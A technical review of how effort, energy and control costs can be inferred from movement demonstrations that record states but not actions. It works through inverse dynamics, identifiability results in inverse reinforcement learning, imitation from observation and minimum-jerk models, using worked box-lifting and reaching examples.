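# Inferring effort, energy and control costs from demonstrations that show movement but not actions

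## What a record of movement shows and what it leaves out

Researchers in biomechanics, robotics and machine learning all try to infer from demonstrations how much speed, accuracy or comfort a mover would give up to save effort. The record of a demonstration is usually a video or a motion-capture file. It contains positions at successive moments but no forces, muscle activity or energy, so the analyst has to reconstruct the effort from whatever traces it leaves in the motion.

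Suppose two people each lift a box from the floor to a shelf. The boxes look the same, and the two bodies move along the same path at the same speed, but one box is empty and the other is full of books. The lifts look identical on film, but with the box 40 cm in front of the spine, the empty one, weighing 1 kg, adds about 4 newton-metres of turning force at the lower back, while the full one, weighing 20 kg, adds about 78. Real lifters may reveal the difference in weight by leaning back or slowing down, but mechanics doesn't require them to as long as they can keep their balance.

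In *How Accurately Can Wearable Sensors Assess Low Back Disorder Risks*, Nurse, Elstub and colleagues (2023) used laboratory recordings of ten people lifting objects of 5 to 23 kg to train two algorithms to estimate the load on the back. One used only the motion of the trunk, and the other also used the forces under the feet. The researchers then simulated thousands of working days and compared each algorithm's estimate of back-injury risk with the estimate from the full laboratory data. The correlation was between 0.20 and 0.56 with trunk motion alone, and adding the foot forces raised it to between 0.93 and 0.98. Trunk motion did poorly partly because the risk formula doubles damage with roughly every 18 newton-metres of extra load, so modest errors in load become large errors in risk. A recording of the whole body would also hold more information than one of the trunk alone.

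### States, actions and the price of acting

The terms for this problem come from control theory and reinforcement learning. A *state* describes the situation at one instant. For the lifter, it consists of the joint angles, how fast the joints are turning, and where the box is. An *action* is what the agent does to change the state. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, distinguish states, which are observable quantities such as location, from actions, which are internal control signals such as motor commands. Some modellers treat the torque (turning force) at each joint as the action, and others use the excitation of each muscle. The choice matters because torque is easier to infer from movement than muscle excitation is.

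A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. An *action-free demonstration* is a trajectory with the actions struck out, which is what a camera delivers. A *cost function* assigns a number to each step, and the agent tries to keep the total low; a *reward function* is the same thing with the sign reversed. For the lifter one might write

total cost = sum over time of [ g(s) + λ · e(s, a) ]

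where s is the state and a the action. The term g(s) covers the task: the box should end up on the shelf, soon, and without hitting anything. The term e(s, a) is the *action cost*, which depends on what the lifter does and not only on where the body goes. The weight λ is the price of acting. A lifter with a high λ will accept a slower or clumsier lift to save a unit of effort.

The standard methods for learning a cost function c(s, a) need the demonstrator's actions. They search for a cost under which the demonstrator does better, on average, than anyone behaving differently, which requires adding up c(s, a) over the demonstrator's steps. Torabi and colleagues avoided this problem by redefining the cost as a function of one state and the next, c(s, s′). This is reasonable for their aim, which was an imitator that has the same effect on the world as the demonstrator, by whatever actions. But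 it gives both box-lifters exactly the same cost. The weight of the box could be added to the state, but the camera does not record that either.

### What "effort" can mean

Halperin and Vigotsky complain in *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort* (2024) that researchers define effort in several conflicting ways. In the study of movement, the word refers to at least six quantities.

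*Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for three costs that come from mechanics. *Squared torque* adds up the square of the torque at each joint. *Torque change* adds up the square of the rate at which torque varies, so it penalises abrupt effort more than sustained effort. *Absolute work* multiplies torque by joint velocity to get power, and counts that power as a cost whether the muscles are driving the limb or braking it. The paper's formula sums power over the joints before taking the absolute value, so if the shoulder drives while the elbow brakes, the two can nearly cancel. Taking the absolute value at each joint instead would count both.

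The next two are physiological. *Muscle activation* runs from 0 to 1 for each muscle, and modellers usually raise it to a power, such as 2, 3 or sometimes 10, before adding it up. A power of 10 in effect penalises only the hardest-working muscle. *Metabolic energy* is the chemical energy the body spends, which laboratories estimate from oxygen consumption. *A PRISMA systematic review through time on predictive musculoskeletal simulations* (Denayer, Alfio and colleagues, 2025) covers 114 papers. Of those using optimisation, 73% sought to reduce effort or energy in some form. They split almost evenly between muscle activation (43%) and metabolic cost or cost of transport, the energy spent per unit of weight and distance (40%).

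The last is *felt effort*. *Dietary interventions interact with the perception of effort and enhance endurance performance* repeats a standard definition of it: "the conscious sensation of how hard, heavy, and strenuous a physical task is".

Effort, energy and control costs tend to rise and fall together during ordinary walking or reaching, but they are not interchangeable. They diverge, for example, when a person holds a full box still at chest height.

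| Measure | What it adds up | While the box is held still |
|---|---|---|
| Squared torque | Square of the torque at each joint | Positive, and larger for a heavier box |
| Torque change | Square of the rate of change of torque | Zero while the torque is steady |
| Absolute work | Size of torque times joint velocity | Zero |
| Muscle activation | Activation of each muscle, raised to a power | Positive |
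| Metabolic energy | Chemical energy spent | Positive |
| Felt effort | The person's own rating | Positive, and can climb with the force unchanged |

A person holding a box motionless uses energy but does no mechanical work, because work is force times displacement and nothing moves. Muralidhar, Marin and colleagues (2023), in *Metabolic cost for isometric force scales nonlinearly*, measured the energy people use to hold a posture. Eight young men alternated between standing upright and holding a bent-knee squat for six to seven minutes at a time, while the researchers recorded their breathing gases and computed the torques at ankle, knee and hip. Energy use above the baseline rose with torque to the power 1.64, so doubling the torque roughly tripled the extra energy used. The exponent is somewhat uncertain, because the best fit ranged from 1.5 to 1.8 depending on how the three joints were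 weighted. But several earlier models based on mechanical work were clearly wrong to put the energy used in a steady hold at exactly zero.

Minimising muscle activation and minimising metabolic energy can also lead to different movements. *Behavioural energetics in human locomotion* (McAllister, Chen and Selinger, 2025) describes an experiment in which people had to choose between walking in a crouch, which works certain leg muscles very hard, and walking up an incline, which burns more energy overall. They chose the incline. An observer who assumed that walkers minimise energy would have seen this choice as a mistake.

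Felt effort is the loosest of the six. When a cuff restricts blood flow to a limb, people report more effort while producing the same force, according to the studies gathered in *A hierarchical integration model of effort perception*. Researchers also disagree about how fast the cost of effort grows. In *Cognitive control as a multivariate optimization problem*, Ritz, Leng and Shenhav (2021) note that people behave as if effort grew with the square of muscle force, whereas metabolic demand should grow in proportion to force. They take the mismatch as a hint that effort is more than energy. The squat data weaken that argument, since an exponent of 1.64 is closer to 2 than to 1. *Using metabolic energy to quantify the subjective value of physical effort* reports a similar pattern for the arm, where energy use rose slightly faster than in proportion to the resistance. Some of the disagreement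 about how people value effort may therefore arise because some laboratories plot it against force and others against energy.

### From motion back to torque

If the forces on a body determine how it accelerates, then its accelerations, plus some knowledge of the body, should determine the forces. That computation is *inverse dynamics*. For a chain of limbs it reads

τ = M(q) · q̈ + C(q, q̇) + G(q) − E

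Here q stands for the joint angles, q̇ for their velocities and q̈ for their accelerations, and τ is the torque at each joint. M(q) is the mass matrix, which measures how hard the limbs are to accelerate in the current posture. C(q, q̇) contains the velocity terms, which are the Coriolis and centrifugal forces that one moving segment exerts on the others. G(q) is the torque needed to hold the limbs up against gravity. E is the torque that outside forces produce at the joints, chiefly the floor pushing on the feet and the box pulling on the hands. *Learning human joint torques from pixels* (Chen and Cheng, 2026) puts the outside forces on the other side of the equation, which is equivalent.

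When a person is still, the acceleration and velocity terms are zero, leaving only gravity and the outside forces. *Biomechanical Load of Neck and Lumbar Joints in Open-Surgery Training* applies the method to trainee surgeons who kept their necks and trunks mostly still for 50 minutes on average. A film of them would show little movement, but the equation gives a load on the neck and lower back at every moment.

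Calculating torques from movement requires information that a camera does not record. *Getting Started with Inverse Dynamics*, a manual page for the widely used musculoskeletal simulation program OpenSim, lists three required files: the motion, a body model with the mass and inertia of every segment, and a record of the external loads. According to the manual, the user must measure or model all external forces to get accurate torques. For example, if a person lifts a box and the analyst leaves it out of the calculation, the same movement will give the same torques whether the box is empty or full.

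Even with every input available, the calculated joint torques are uncertain, because the accelerations come from differentiating measured positions twice, and each differentiation magnifies noise. In *ForceBody*, Kwon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 8,732 motion-capture trials with measured ground forces, disturbed the joint angles at random by about 1.6 degrees, a realistic error for such data, and ran each frame through inverse dynamics a thousand times. In running, the typical spread of the resulting torques was half the size of the torque itself. In walking it was 92%, and in quiet standing 128%, though the standing figure is high mainly because the torques are tiny. These figures cover only errors in the joint angles, because the study held ground forces and body masses fixed. No one can check the torques directly, because no instrument measures the torque at a living joint from outside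 the body.

When video is the only record, the missing inputs usually come from other models. The pipeline in *BioHuman* (2026) estimates the person's height and mass, feeds them with the joint motion to a program that synthesises plausible ground forces, and then runs inverse dynamics. This may work well for someone walking unencumbered, but the pipeline has no input for the weight of a box the person is carrying.

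Even perfectly estimated torques don't show how hard each muscle pulls, because they are *net* torques and a joint has more muscles than it needs. A net torque of 10 newton-metres at the elbow could come from the bending muscles pulling with 10 while the straightening muscles stay slack, or from the benders pulling with 40 and the straighteners with 30, which takes far more effort. The effort of this simultaneous pulling, called co-contraction, can't be inferred from motion even when the masses and outside forces are all known. OpenSim's *How Inverse Dynamics Works* gives a related warning that the net force across a joint is not the force with which the bones press on each other, because that contact force includes the pull of the muscles.

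Biomechanists routinely go further and divide the net torque among the muscles. Muralidhar and colleagues explain that the convention is to choose the division that minimises the sum of squared muscle stresses. This is a sensible working assumption for estimating the load on a knee, but it is circular for inferring what the mover was minimising, because the analyst obtained the muscle forces by assuming an effort cost.

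### Running optimal control in reverse

Optimal control starts from a body, a task and a cost function, and computes the movement that achieves the task while minimizing the cost function. *Inverse optimal control* starts from a movement and looks for the cost function that the movement would minimize. In this setting, inverse reinforcement learning is another name for the same problem.

In a common procedure, the analyst writes the cost as a weighted sum of candidate terms, such as squared torque, absolute work and time taken, and finds the weights using two nested loops. The outer loop proposes weights, the inner loop computes the best movement under them, and the outer loop then adjusts them until the computed movement resembles the recorded one. Mehrdad and colleagues used a faster probabilistic variant, with seven candidate terms, on recordings of people reaching towards a bar. Three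 of the terms involve torque. The other four can be calculated from the motion alone, except for one that also requires the masses of the limbs. The recordings consist of marker positions at the shoulder, elbow and wrist, so any torque in the analysis is calculated from a model of the arm that uses masses from anthropometric tables.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the inverse problem for demonstrations that include actions as ill-posed, because several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. If the actions aren't recorded, the analyst has to infer them as well as the reward function.

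The goal of a movement is often obvious from the film, but a robot that copies the path will succeed only as long as nothing changes. *What makes a reach movement effortful* opens with the example of carrying groceries from the car in one trip or two. Both get the food to the kitchen, but one trip is quicker and harder, and risks dropping everything. Which one a person will choose tomorrow, with heavier bags or a sore shoulder, depends on how they weigh effort against time and risk. The same applies to the two box-lifters. If each were offered a lower shelf at the far end of the room, an observer who knew only that boxes go on shelves could not predict who would walk over to it.

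The effort an action takes matters even more to people who build devices to help others move, because the devices change it. McAllister and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tied a light spring between runners' legs to make them easier to swing. The runners switched to shorter, quicker steps, which also reduced the work their legs did against the ground, so they saved more energy than the spring alone would have saved them. By some estimates, this kind of adjustment by the wearer accounts for between a quarter and two-thirds of the energy that assistive exoskeletons save. Recordings of unassisted running would have shown a designer the old stride in detail, but the designer could not have predicted the new one without some estimate of how much energy each part of the stride took.

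## What can be proved about recovering action costs from states

The simplest problem of this kind with an exact answer is a hand returning to a target along a straight line. Let x be the distance from the target and u the activation that drives the hand, with

dx/dt = b · u

The number b is the strength of the actuator, meaning the speed that one unit of activation produces. The mover pays for being away from the target and for activation, and minimises

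total cost = ∫ ( q · x² + r · u² ) dt

with no deadline. The action cost is r · u², and the ratio r/q does the job that the price λ did in the previous section.

The best path is an exponential decay, x(t) = x₀ · e^(−kt), which leaves only the rate k to find. On such a path the velocity is −kx, so the activation is −kx/b, and the integral comes to (x₀²/2) · (q/k + r·k/b²). A slow return makes the first term large and a fast return makes the second large. The sum is smallest at

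k = b · √(q/r)

The starting point and k determine the entire curve, so they are all a camera can measure. If k = 2, an observer who assumes b = 1 infers that r/q is 1/4. If b is really 0.5, then r/q is 1/16, and the observer has overstated the weight on effort fourfold.

More film would not correct the error. Activation is velocity divided by b, so the action cost r · u² equals (r/b²) times velocity squared. Two movers with the same q and the same r/b² therefore assign the same cost to every path, so they choose the same path from any starting point and under any deadline. Every positive k is also optimal for some value of r/q, so a perfect fit isn't evidence that the mover was economising.

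Rudolf Kalman raised the general problem in 1964, when he asked whether someone who watches an optimal controller can recover the coefficients of its quadratic cost. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the field back to that question. The problem contains three tasks that are easy to confuse. Reproducing the hand's motion requires only k. Recovering the action cost also requires the actuator's strength, b. Whether b is needed to predict motion with a different body or load depends on the change. Doubling the actuator's strength doubles k whatever b was, so an observer with the wrong b still predicts correctly. But if the actuator is replaced with one of strength 1, an observer who wrongly thought b was already 1 expects no change, while the real hand speeds up from k = 2 to k = 4.

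A record of the activations can help when the body's dynamics are unknown. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) studies this case for movers of this linear-quadratic type. In general, the observer can recover only a class of explanations that all generate the same data. The observer can recover the dynamics when the mover's response to a given error changes over time, as it does when a deadline approaches. Without the activations, the observer can't separate b from r even when the response changes in this way.

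### Two muscles, one motion

Most joints have opposing muscles that can only pull, so the net control is u = u₁ − u₂, where the activations u₁ and u₂ cannot be negative. Activations of (3, 0) and (5, 2) both give u = 3 and the same motion. If the cost is the sum of the squared activations, the first pair costs 9 and the second 29. An analyst who assumes that people minimise only this sum will infer a cost of 9, because such a person would never choose (5, 2). But people do co-contract, tensing both muscles at once, as measurements of muscle activity in a later section show.

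Co-contraction also distorts the price that an observer would infer from the motion. Write S for the total activation u₁ + u₂. Then

u₁² + u₂² = S²/2 + u²/2

A mover who stiffens the joint by holding S at 7 expends a constant effort of 24.5, which cannot be detected from the motion, plus u²/2 for the net pull. A relaxed mover expends only u². Increasing the net pull takes less extra effort for the stiff mover because, for each added unit, one muscle can rise by half a unit while the other falls by half a unit. With the same r, the stiff mover will therefore return to the target about 1.4 times as fast. An observer who assumed both movers were relaxed would conclude that the stiff one minds effort half as much, although at a net pull of 3 the stiff one expends more than three times as much effort.

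Copying the motion does not require recovering the action cost. If the body moves deterministically, each transition from state s to state s′ can be assigned the cost of the lowest-cost action that produces it. A mover who minimises this transition cost follows the same path as one who minimises the original cost. This justifies the cost c(s, s′) that Torabi and colleagues use in their method, GAIfO. They point out that several policies can share one distribution of transitions. In the one-muscle example, the transition cost is (r/b²) times velocity squared. Because this cost includes the original actuator's strength, it becomes wrong when the actuator changes.

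### When the missing actions make no difference

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, worked out exactly how much an imitator loses by not seeing actions. They compare how often the imitator and the demonstrator visit each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. Their measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. If imitator and demonstrator have the same body, then

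mismatch in (s, a) − mismatch in (s, s′) = mismatch in a, given (s, s′)

An imitator that sees actions tries to reduce the first term, while one that sees only states can reduce the second. Yang and colleagues call the difference between the terms the *inverse dynamics disagreement*. It measures how differently the imitator and the demonstrator choose among actions that would produce the same transition.

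The proof calculates the mismatch over the full triple (s, a, s′) in two ways. First, it equals the mismatch over the pair (s, a), because both bodies obey the same laws and so s′ follows from s and a in the same way for each. Second, it equals the mismatch in transitions plus the mismatch in the actions behind them. The difference between the mismatch over (s, a) and the mismatch in transitions is therefore the mismatch in those actions.

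Suppose a demonstrator with two muscles uses activations (3, 0) on 80% of steps and (5, 2) on the rest, while an imitator uses each pair on half of the steps. Their motions are identical, so the mismatch in transitions is zero. The inverse dynamics disagreement is about 0.22, and the average squared activation is 13 for the demonstrator and 19 for the imitator. Training on states alone gives the imitator no signal to reduce its average from 19 to 13.

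When only one action can produce each transition, the disagreement is zero and the actions add nothing. Yang and colleagues checked this in a grid where an agent could move to a neighbouring cell in one or more ways, such as walking or jumping. They compared GAIfO with its parent method GAIL, which also uses the demonstrator's actions. With one way to make each move, the two methods earned the same reward. As the number of ways grew, both methods got worse and GAIfO fell further behind GAIL.

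To narrow the gap, Yang and colleagues reward the imitator for varying its states and actions as much as possible, which limits how far its choices can be from the demonstrator's when the demonstrator's actions are unknown. The reward does not reveal which actions the demonstrator used, and it gives an imitator that spreads its choices evenly over levels of co-contraction no incentive to save effort.

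Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration* that the gap is practically zero for ordinary robots. They start from the equation of motion in the previous section, leave out the outside forces, and treat the joint torques u as the action. If two torques u₀ and u₁ cause the same transition over a short time step, they cause nearly the same acceleration, so M⁻¹(u₀ − u₁) ≈ 0, where M is the mass matrix. Since M is invertible, u₀ ≈ u₁. Each transition therefore has essentially one action, and the disagreement approaches zero. They extend the result to bodies with small, bounded randomness, provided the policies vary smoothly with the action.

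Yang and colleagues require only that each transition has a single action, and Cheng and colleagues require the same. Cheng and colleagues present their condition as much weaker, taking the earlier paper to require that no action ever appears in two different transitions. Their paper adds an argument that torque-driven robots satisfy the condition.

The two groups' results differ even on the same simulated bodies. On a one-legged hopper, Yang and colleagues report a score of 3,250 for GAIL and 1,021 for GAIfO, while Cheng and colleagues report 3,230 for GAIL and 3,252 for GAIfO. Cheng and colleagues attribute earlier gaps to unstable training, and show that rescaling the networks' inputs makes a large difference. Their explanation is more plausible because the hopper has one motor per joint, so it should show no gap under Yang and colleagues' theory. Cheng and colleagues did not test the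 four-legged "ant", where Yang and colleagues found their widest gap.

The equivalence does not hold when muscles are redundant. If the action is a list of muscle activations a, then the net torque is u = R · a, where R contains each muscle's leverage at each joint. Repeating the proof gives R · (a₀ − a₁) ≈ 0, but with more muscles than joints this no longer implies that a₀ and a₁ are equal. In the two-muscle joint, R is (1, −1), so adding 2 to both activations leaves the net torque unchanged. The theorem therefore applies to the net torque but not to how the muscles share it.

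Even the torques are not always unique. Someone carrying a box between two flat palms can press harder from both sides, which raises the torques at the shoulders while the arms and box follow the same path. Cheng and colleagues' equation has no term for such contact forces. Yang and colleagues had already described a similar case, where countless combinations of joint forces in a robot hand with redundant joints produce the same change of pose. The equivalence also assumes that imitator and demonstrator have the same dynamics, which is not true when a robot copies a person.

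### Seeing the actions is not enough

Cao and colleagues proved that the reward is still far from unique even if the observer sees every action and has unlimited data and a perfect model of the body. They assumed a mover who usually takes the best action but sometimes takes others, choosing worse actions less often. This randomness helps the observer, because how often the mover chooses each action shows how much better one is than another, whereas a mover who always took the best action would reveal only which one it was.

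Let π(a|s) be the probability of action a in state s, α the amount of randomness, and γ the discount factor, which is the weight that the mover gives to the next step relative to this one. Choose any number v(s) for each state. Then the reward

f(s, a) = α · log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · (average of v over the next state)

makes exactly the observed behaviour optimal, and v turns out to be the long-run value of each state to such a mover. Every reward that explains the behaviour has this form. The observed choices fix the first term and place no restriction on v.

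The earlier box-lifting example shows how much freedom this leaves. Suppose having the box on the shelf brings 1 unit of reward per step, lifting it costs 5 units of effort, lowering it costs 2, and γ is 0.9. The first column below lists this person's rewards. The second adds v(s) − γ · v(s′) to each entry, with v set to 0 for the floor and −10 for the shelf.

| Where the box is and what the person does | First reward | Second reward |
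|---|---|---|
| On the floor, leaves it | 0 | 0 |
| On the floor, lifts it | −5 | +4 |
| On the shelf, leaves it | +1 | 0 |
| On the shelf, takes it down | −1 | −11 |

Two different rewards can produce behaviour with exactly the same probabilities. In one, the person dislikes lifting a box but wants it on the shelf. In the other, the person enjoys lifting the box, doesn't care where it is, and hates taking it down. We therefore can't tell from the behaviour even whether the person dislikes or enjoys lifting.

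The observer can still recover the total cost of the round trip, but not how it divides between lifting the box and taking it down. Compared with leaving the box alone, the round trip costs 5 + 2 = 7 under the first reward and −4 + 11 = 7 under the second.

Cao and colleagues explain the amount of freedom in the reward by counting. With n states and k actions in each, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the behaviour supplies only n × (k − 1) numbers, which leaves n free. In their numerical test, with 10 states and 5 actions, 40 observed numbers had to determine 50 unknown ones. From six random starting points, their fitting procedure found rewards that reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but were wrong.

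The reason, according to *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), is that behaviour depends only on differences in value between the actions available in a state, so it doesn't reveal anything that raises all their values equally. Economists had already met this problem in models of people's choices over time. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar with a version of the theorem in 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions, such as those of a moving body, and adds that rewards are also unconstrained in states the mover never visits.

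One remedy is to assume that the reward of one action is known in every state. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) calls this the *anchor action* and shows that it makes the rest of the reward unique. Resting takes almost no effort, but the reward for resting in a given state also includes whatever that state is worth, so setting it to zero everywhere can give the wrong effort costs. In the box example, setting the reward of leaving the box alone to zero in both places selects the second column of the table, in which lifting has a positive reward. The paper notes that an arbitrary anchor is enough to find some reward that fits the behaviour.

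### Can the record show that effort matters at all?

A weaker aim is to test whether the mover cares about actions at all. Cao and colleagues give an exact condition under which the behaviour is consistent with a reward that depends only on the state. The condition is a system of n × k equations in n unknowns, so most behaviour fails it.

The box-lifter prefers having the box on the shelf at the next step far more strongly when it is already there than when it isn't. If lifting and lowering were both free, the strength of this preference wouldn't depend on where the box is now. The difference in strength is the round-trip cost of 7, so an observer can rule out indifference to effort.

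Even if a state-only reward exists, it may not be unique. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if some third state can lead to either one, depending on the action. When the state and action fully determine the next state, the state-only reward is unique up to an added constant if and only if chains of these links connect all the states.

The test has a physical meaning in their version of the moving hand, which has discrete steps and random disturbances. If the disturbances don't depend on the action, a quadratic reward that depends only on the state can explain the behaviour only if the mover cancels the whole expected error in a single step. A mover with no action cost has no reason to approach the target gradually, so gradual movement, which is visible in the states, is some evidence of an action cost.

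The evidence is weaker when larger actions are also noisier, as they are for muscles. By the same formula, if the standard deviation of the disturbance is as large as the effect of the action, a mover with no effort cost will correct only half the error at each step, to avoid the noise. From the states alone, this looks like an attempt to save effort. Some costs produce more distinctive patterns, such as the silent periods in muscles predicted by the inactivation theorem. A later section covers the theorem and the experiments.

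A record of movement can also be inconsistent with every set of positive action costs. *On Learning Action Costs from Input Plans* (Morales, Pozanco and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of one traveller who goes from A to B through C, and another who goes from A to C through B, although direct routes exist. If both face the same costs and take the cheapest route, then A to C plus C to B costs no more than A to B, and A to B plus B to C costs no more than A to C. Adding the two inequalities shows that C to B plus B to C costs no more than zero, which is impossible if every move has a positive cost.

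### Uniqueness by assumption

Proofs that recover a unique cost usually fix part of it in advance. In linear-quadratic problems with many state variables, matrices Q and R replace q and r. Multiplying both matrices by the same positive number doesn't change behaviour, as *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Tracking with Unknown Target States* (2024) notes, so an observer can at best learn them relative to each other.

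*Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems* (2022) goes further and sets R to the identity matrix. Under that assumption and some technical conditions, how the states evolve determines the state cost. With a single actuator, fixing R is only a choice of units, provided the observer knows b. With several actuators, it assumes that a unit of activation has the same cost in every muscle, and whether that is true is part of what a study of effort would be meant to establish.

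The deadline in that problem also matters. *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (2023) finds that the state cost cannot in general be recovered from observed states when the mover regulates a state indefinitely. This is probably because a mover without a deadline always responds to an error in the same way, while one with a deadline responds differently as time runs out, which gives the observer more equations from which to infer the cost.

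Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, count the equations available for inferring the cost of a mover who plans a fixed number of steps ahead, takes the first step and plans again. They assume the observer sees the actions. If the cost has only quadratic terms, then however long the recording, the observer can recover at most m × n parameters, where n is the number of state variables and m the number of actions. A two-joint arm has four state variables (two angles and two velocities) and two actions (the torques), so the limit is 8. A general quadratic cost for this arm has 12 free parameters after removing the common scale, so no recording can determine it. A simpler cost, with one weight for each state variable and action and no interactions, has 5 and may be recoverable.

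Jin and colleagues also prove that an observer can predict actions without knowing the cost. All costs that reproduce the observed actions predict the same action at any state that is a weighted average of observed states, where the weights sum to one and may be negative. For the two-joint arm, every possible state is such an average of five observed states in general position, so an analyst could predict the arm's torques everywhere without being able to identify the cost its owner was minimising. The guarantee holds for the same body and planning horizon, although in their simulations the inferred costs also predicted well at other horizons.

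### Predicting what happens after a change

The ambiguity matters most when the body or the load changes. Suppose the shelf breaks, so every box lifted onto it drops straight back to the floor. Under the first reward in the table, the person would mostly stop lifting, since each lift now costs 5 and achieves nothing. Under the second, the person would keep lifting, for 4 units of pleasure each time. Cao and colleagues compare the general problem to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of policy forecasts. A rule fitted to people's behaviour under one policy may fail under another, because the behaviour was a response to the old policy.

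Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that, for a broad class of movers, an observer must know the reward up to an added constant to guarantee correct predictions. This holds when the predictions must be correct under every small change in how actions affect states, and under any limits on the mover's behaviour. The constant doesn't affect the predictions. For effort, it could stand for the energy a body uses at every moment whatever it does.

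They also show that if the reward is a weighted sum of terms from a short list of candidate costs, and no combination of those terms has the same effect as changing v, then the observed behaviour determines the weights uniquely. This is the hope behind the weighted sums of torque, work and time in the previous section. The condition is easy to check when the observer knows the dynamics, but the result assumes that the list includes every term in the true reward. If the mover also values a stiff joint and the list omits stiffness, the weights may be wrong even though they are unique.

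When a mover reaches a limit on what it can do, its behaviour gives less information about its costs. In one of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's examples, a rule allows the mover to take the better of two actions at most three-quarters of the time. Once the mover reaches that limit, making the better action more attractive doesn't change the behaviour, which therefore gives only a lower bound on how much better that action is. Similarly, if a lifter is already pulling with full strength, a lower effort cost would not make the lift any faster.

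Observing the same mover in a second environment can remove the ambiguity, because the same reward must then fit two sets of choices and each environment restricts v in a different way. Cao and colleagues showed that the reward is then unique up to a constant, as long as the environments differ enough in how actions change the state or in how much the mover discounts the future. In their test, with 10 states and 5 actions, two environments give 50 equations for 20 unknown values, 10 for each environment. When they added behaviour with a discount factor of 0.25 to behaviour with a factor of 0.95, the same fitting procedure found the true reward from all six starting points, apart from the constant and small numerical errors. If the environments barely differ, the theorem's condition can still hold, but small errors in the estimated behaviour will become large errors in the reward.

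The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that predictions can carry over to new settings without complete knowledge of the reward, if the observed environments differ enough from one another.

Handing a person a weight or strapping them into a device is easier than changing how much they discount the future. In the example of the moving hand, such a change can be enough to find r/q even without a record of the actions, if the observer knows the size of the change in absolute terms. Suppose a device adds 0.5 to the actuator's strength. If b was 1, the rate k rises from 2 to 3. If b was 0.5, it rises from 2 to 4. The observer can therefore calculate b from the old and new rates, and then r/q. This wouldn't work with a device that multiplied the strength by a known factor, because k would rise by that factor whatever b was. The method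 also requires that q and r stay the same with the device on, and that the person has practiced enough to move optimally with it. It doesn't solve the problem of the two muscles, because someone who stiffens the joint in both conditions still looks like a relaxed person with half the dislike of effort.

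## Jerk and other stand-ins for effort: what each predicts

Older research works in the opposite direction from inverse optimal control. Researchers assume a cost, compute the movement that minimises it, and compare that movement with recordings of people. If a cost computed from motion alone predicted human movement well enough, an observer might use it in place of effort without needing to know the forces. The best-known candidate is jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

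### The smoothest possible reach

In 1985 Tamar Flash and Neville Hogan proposed that people move the hand so as to keep its total squared jerk as low as possible. For a hand that travels a distance D along a line in time T, that total is

J = ∫ (d³x/dt³)² dt

The hand starts and ends at rest, with zero acceleration at both ends. To find the best movement x(t), add to it a small bump η(t) that leaves the end conditions as they were. To first order, J changes by 2∫ x‴ η‴ dt, and three integrations by parts turn this into −2∫ x⁽⁶⁾ η dt, where x⁽⁶⁾ is the sixth derivative of position. No bump can improve the best movement, so the sixth derivative must be zero throughout. That makes x a polynomial of degree five, and the six end conditions determine its six coefficients. With s = t/T as the fraction of time elapsed,

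x = D · (10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵)

The speed is (D/T) · 30s²(1 − s)², a symmetrical bell that peaks halfway at 30/16 = 1.875 times the mean speed. The jerk is (60D/T³) · (1 − 6s + 6s²), and integrating its square gives

J = 720 · D²/T⁵

A 30 cm reach in 0.65 seconds therefore has a mean speed of 0.46 m/s and a peak of about 0.87 m/s. When the hand moves in a plane, the same curve applies to each coordinate, so the path is straight.

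People come close to this. Their hands follow roughly straight paths with bell-shaped speed curves. *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* (Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues, 2011) reports a bar-reaching experiment in which peak speed was 1.8 to 2.1 times the mean speed.

### What jerk leaves out

The formula for total squared jerk doesn't include mass. If the hand and forearm act like a 2 kg lump, the 30 cm reach needs a peak force of about 8 newtons, or about 29 newtons with a 5 kg weight in the hand. Both reaches have the same total squared jerk, 558 m²/s⁵.

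The formula also always favours slower movement. Doubling the duration divides the total by 32, so no finite duration minimises it. *Forward Inverse Relaxation Model Incorporating Movement Duration Optimization* notes the same problem for trajectory costs in general.

The simplest fix is to add a constant penalty c for each second. For a movement of distance D and duration T, the sum 720D²/T⁵ + cT is smallest when T⁶ = 3600D²/c, so someone who takes 0.65 seconds to move 30 cm should take 0.82 seconds to move 60 cm. An observer can calculate c, relative to the weight on jerk, from the distance and duration. But this estimate also reflects everything else that affects speed, so a person who slows down because the box is heavy will appear to be in less of a hurry.

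### Costs that involve force

Uno, Kawato and Suzuki (1989), in *Formation and Control of Optimal Trajectory in Human Multijoint Arm Movement*, found it strange that the best movement should be independent of the arm's length, its load and any outside force. They kept the idea of smoothness but applied it to the torques τᵢ at the joints:

C = ½ ∫ Σ (dτᵢ/dt)² dt

This is the *minimum torque-change* model. The other two mechanical costs from the start of this report are squared torque, ∫ Σ τᵢ² dt, and absolute work, ∫ Σ |τᵢ · θ̇ᵢ| dt, where θ̇ᵢ is the speed at which joint i turns.

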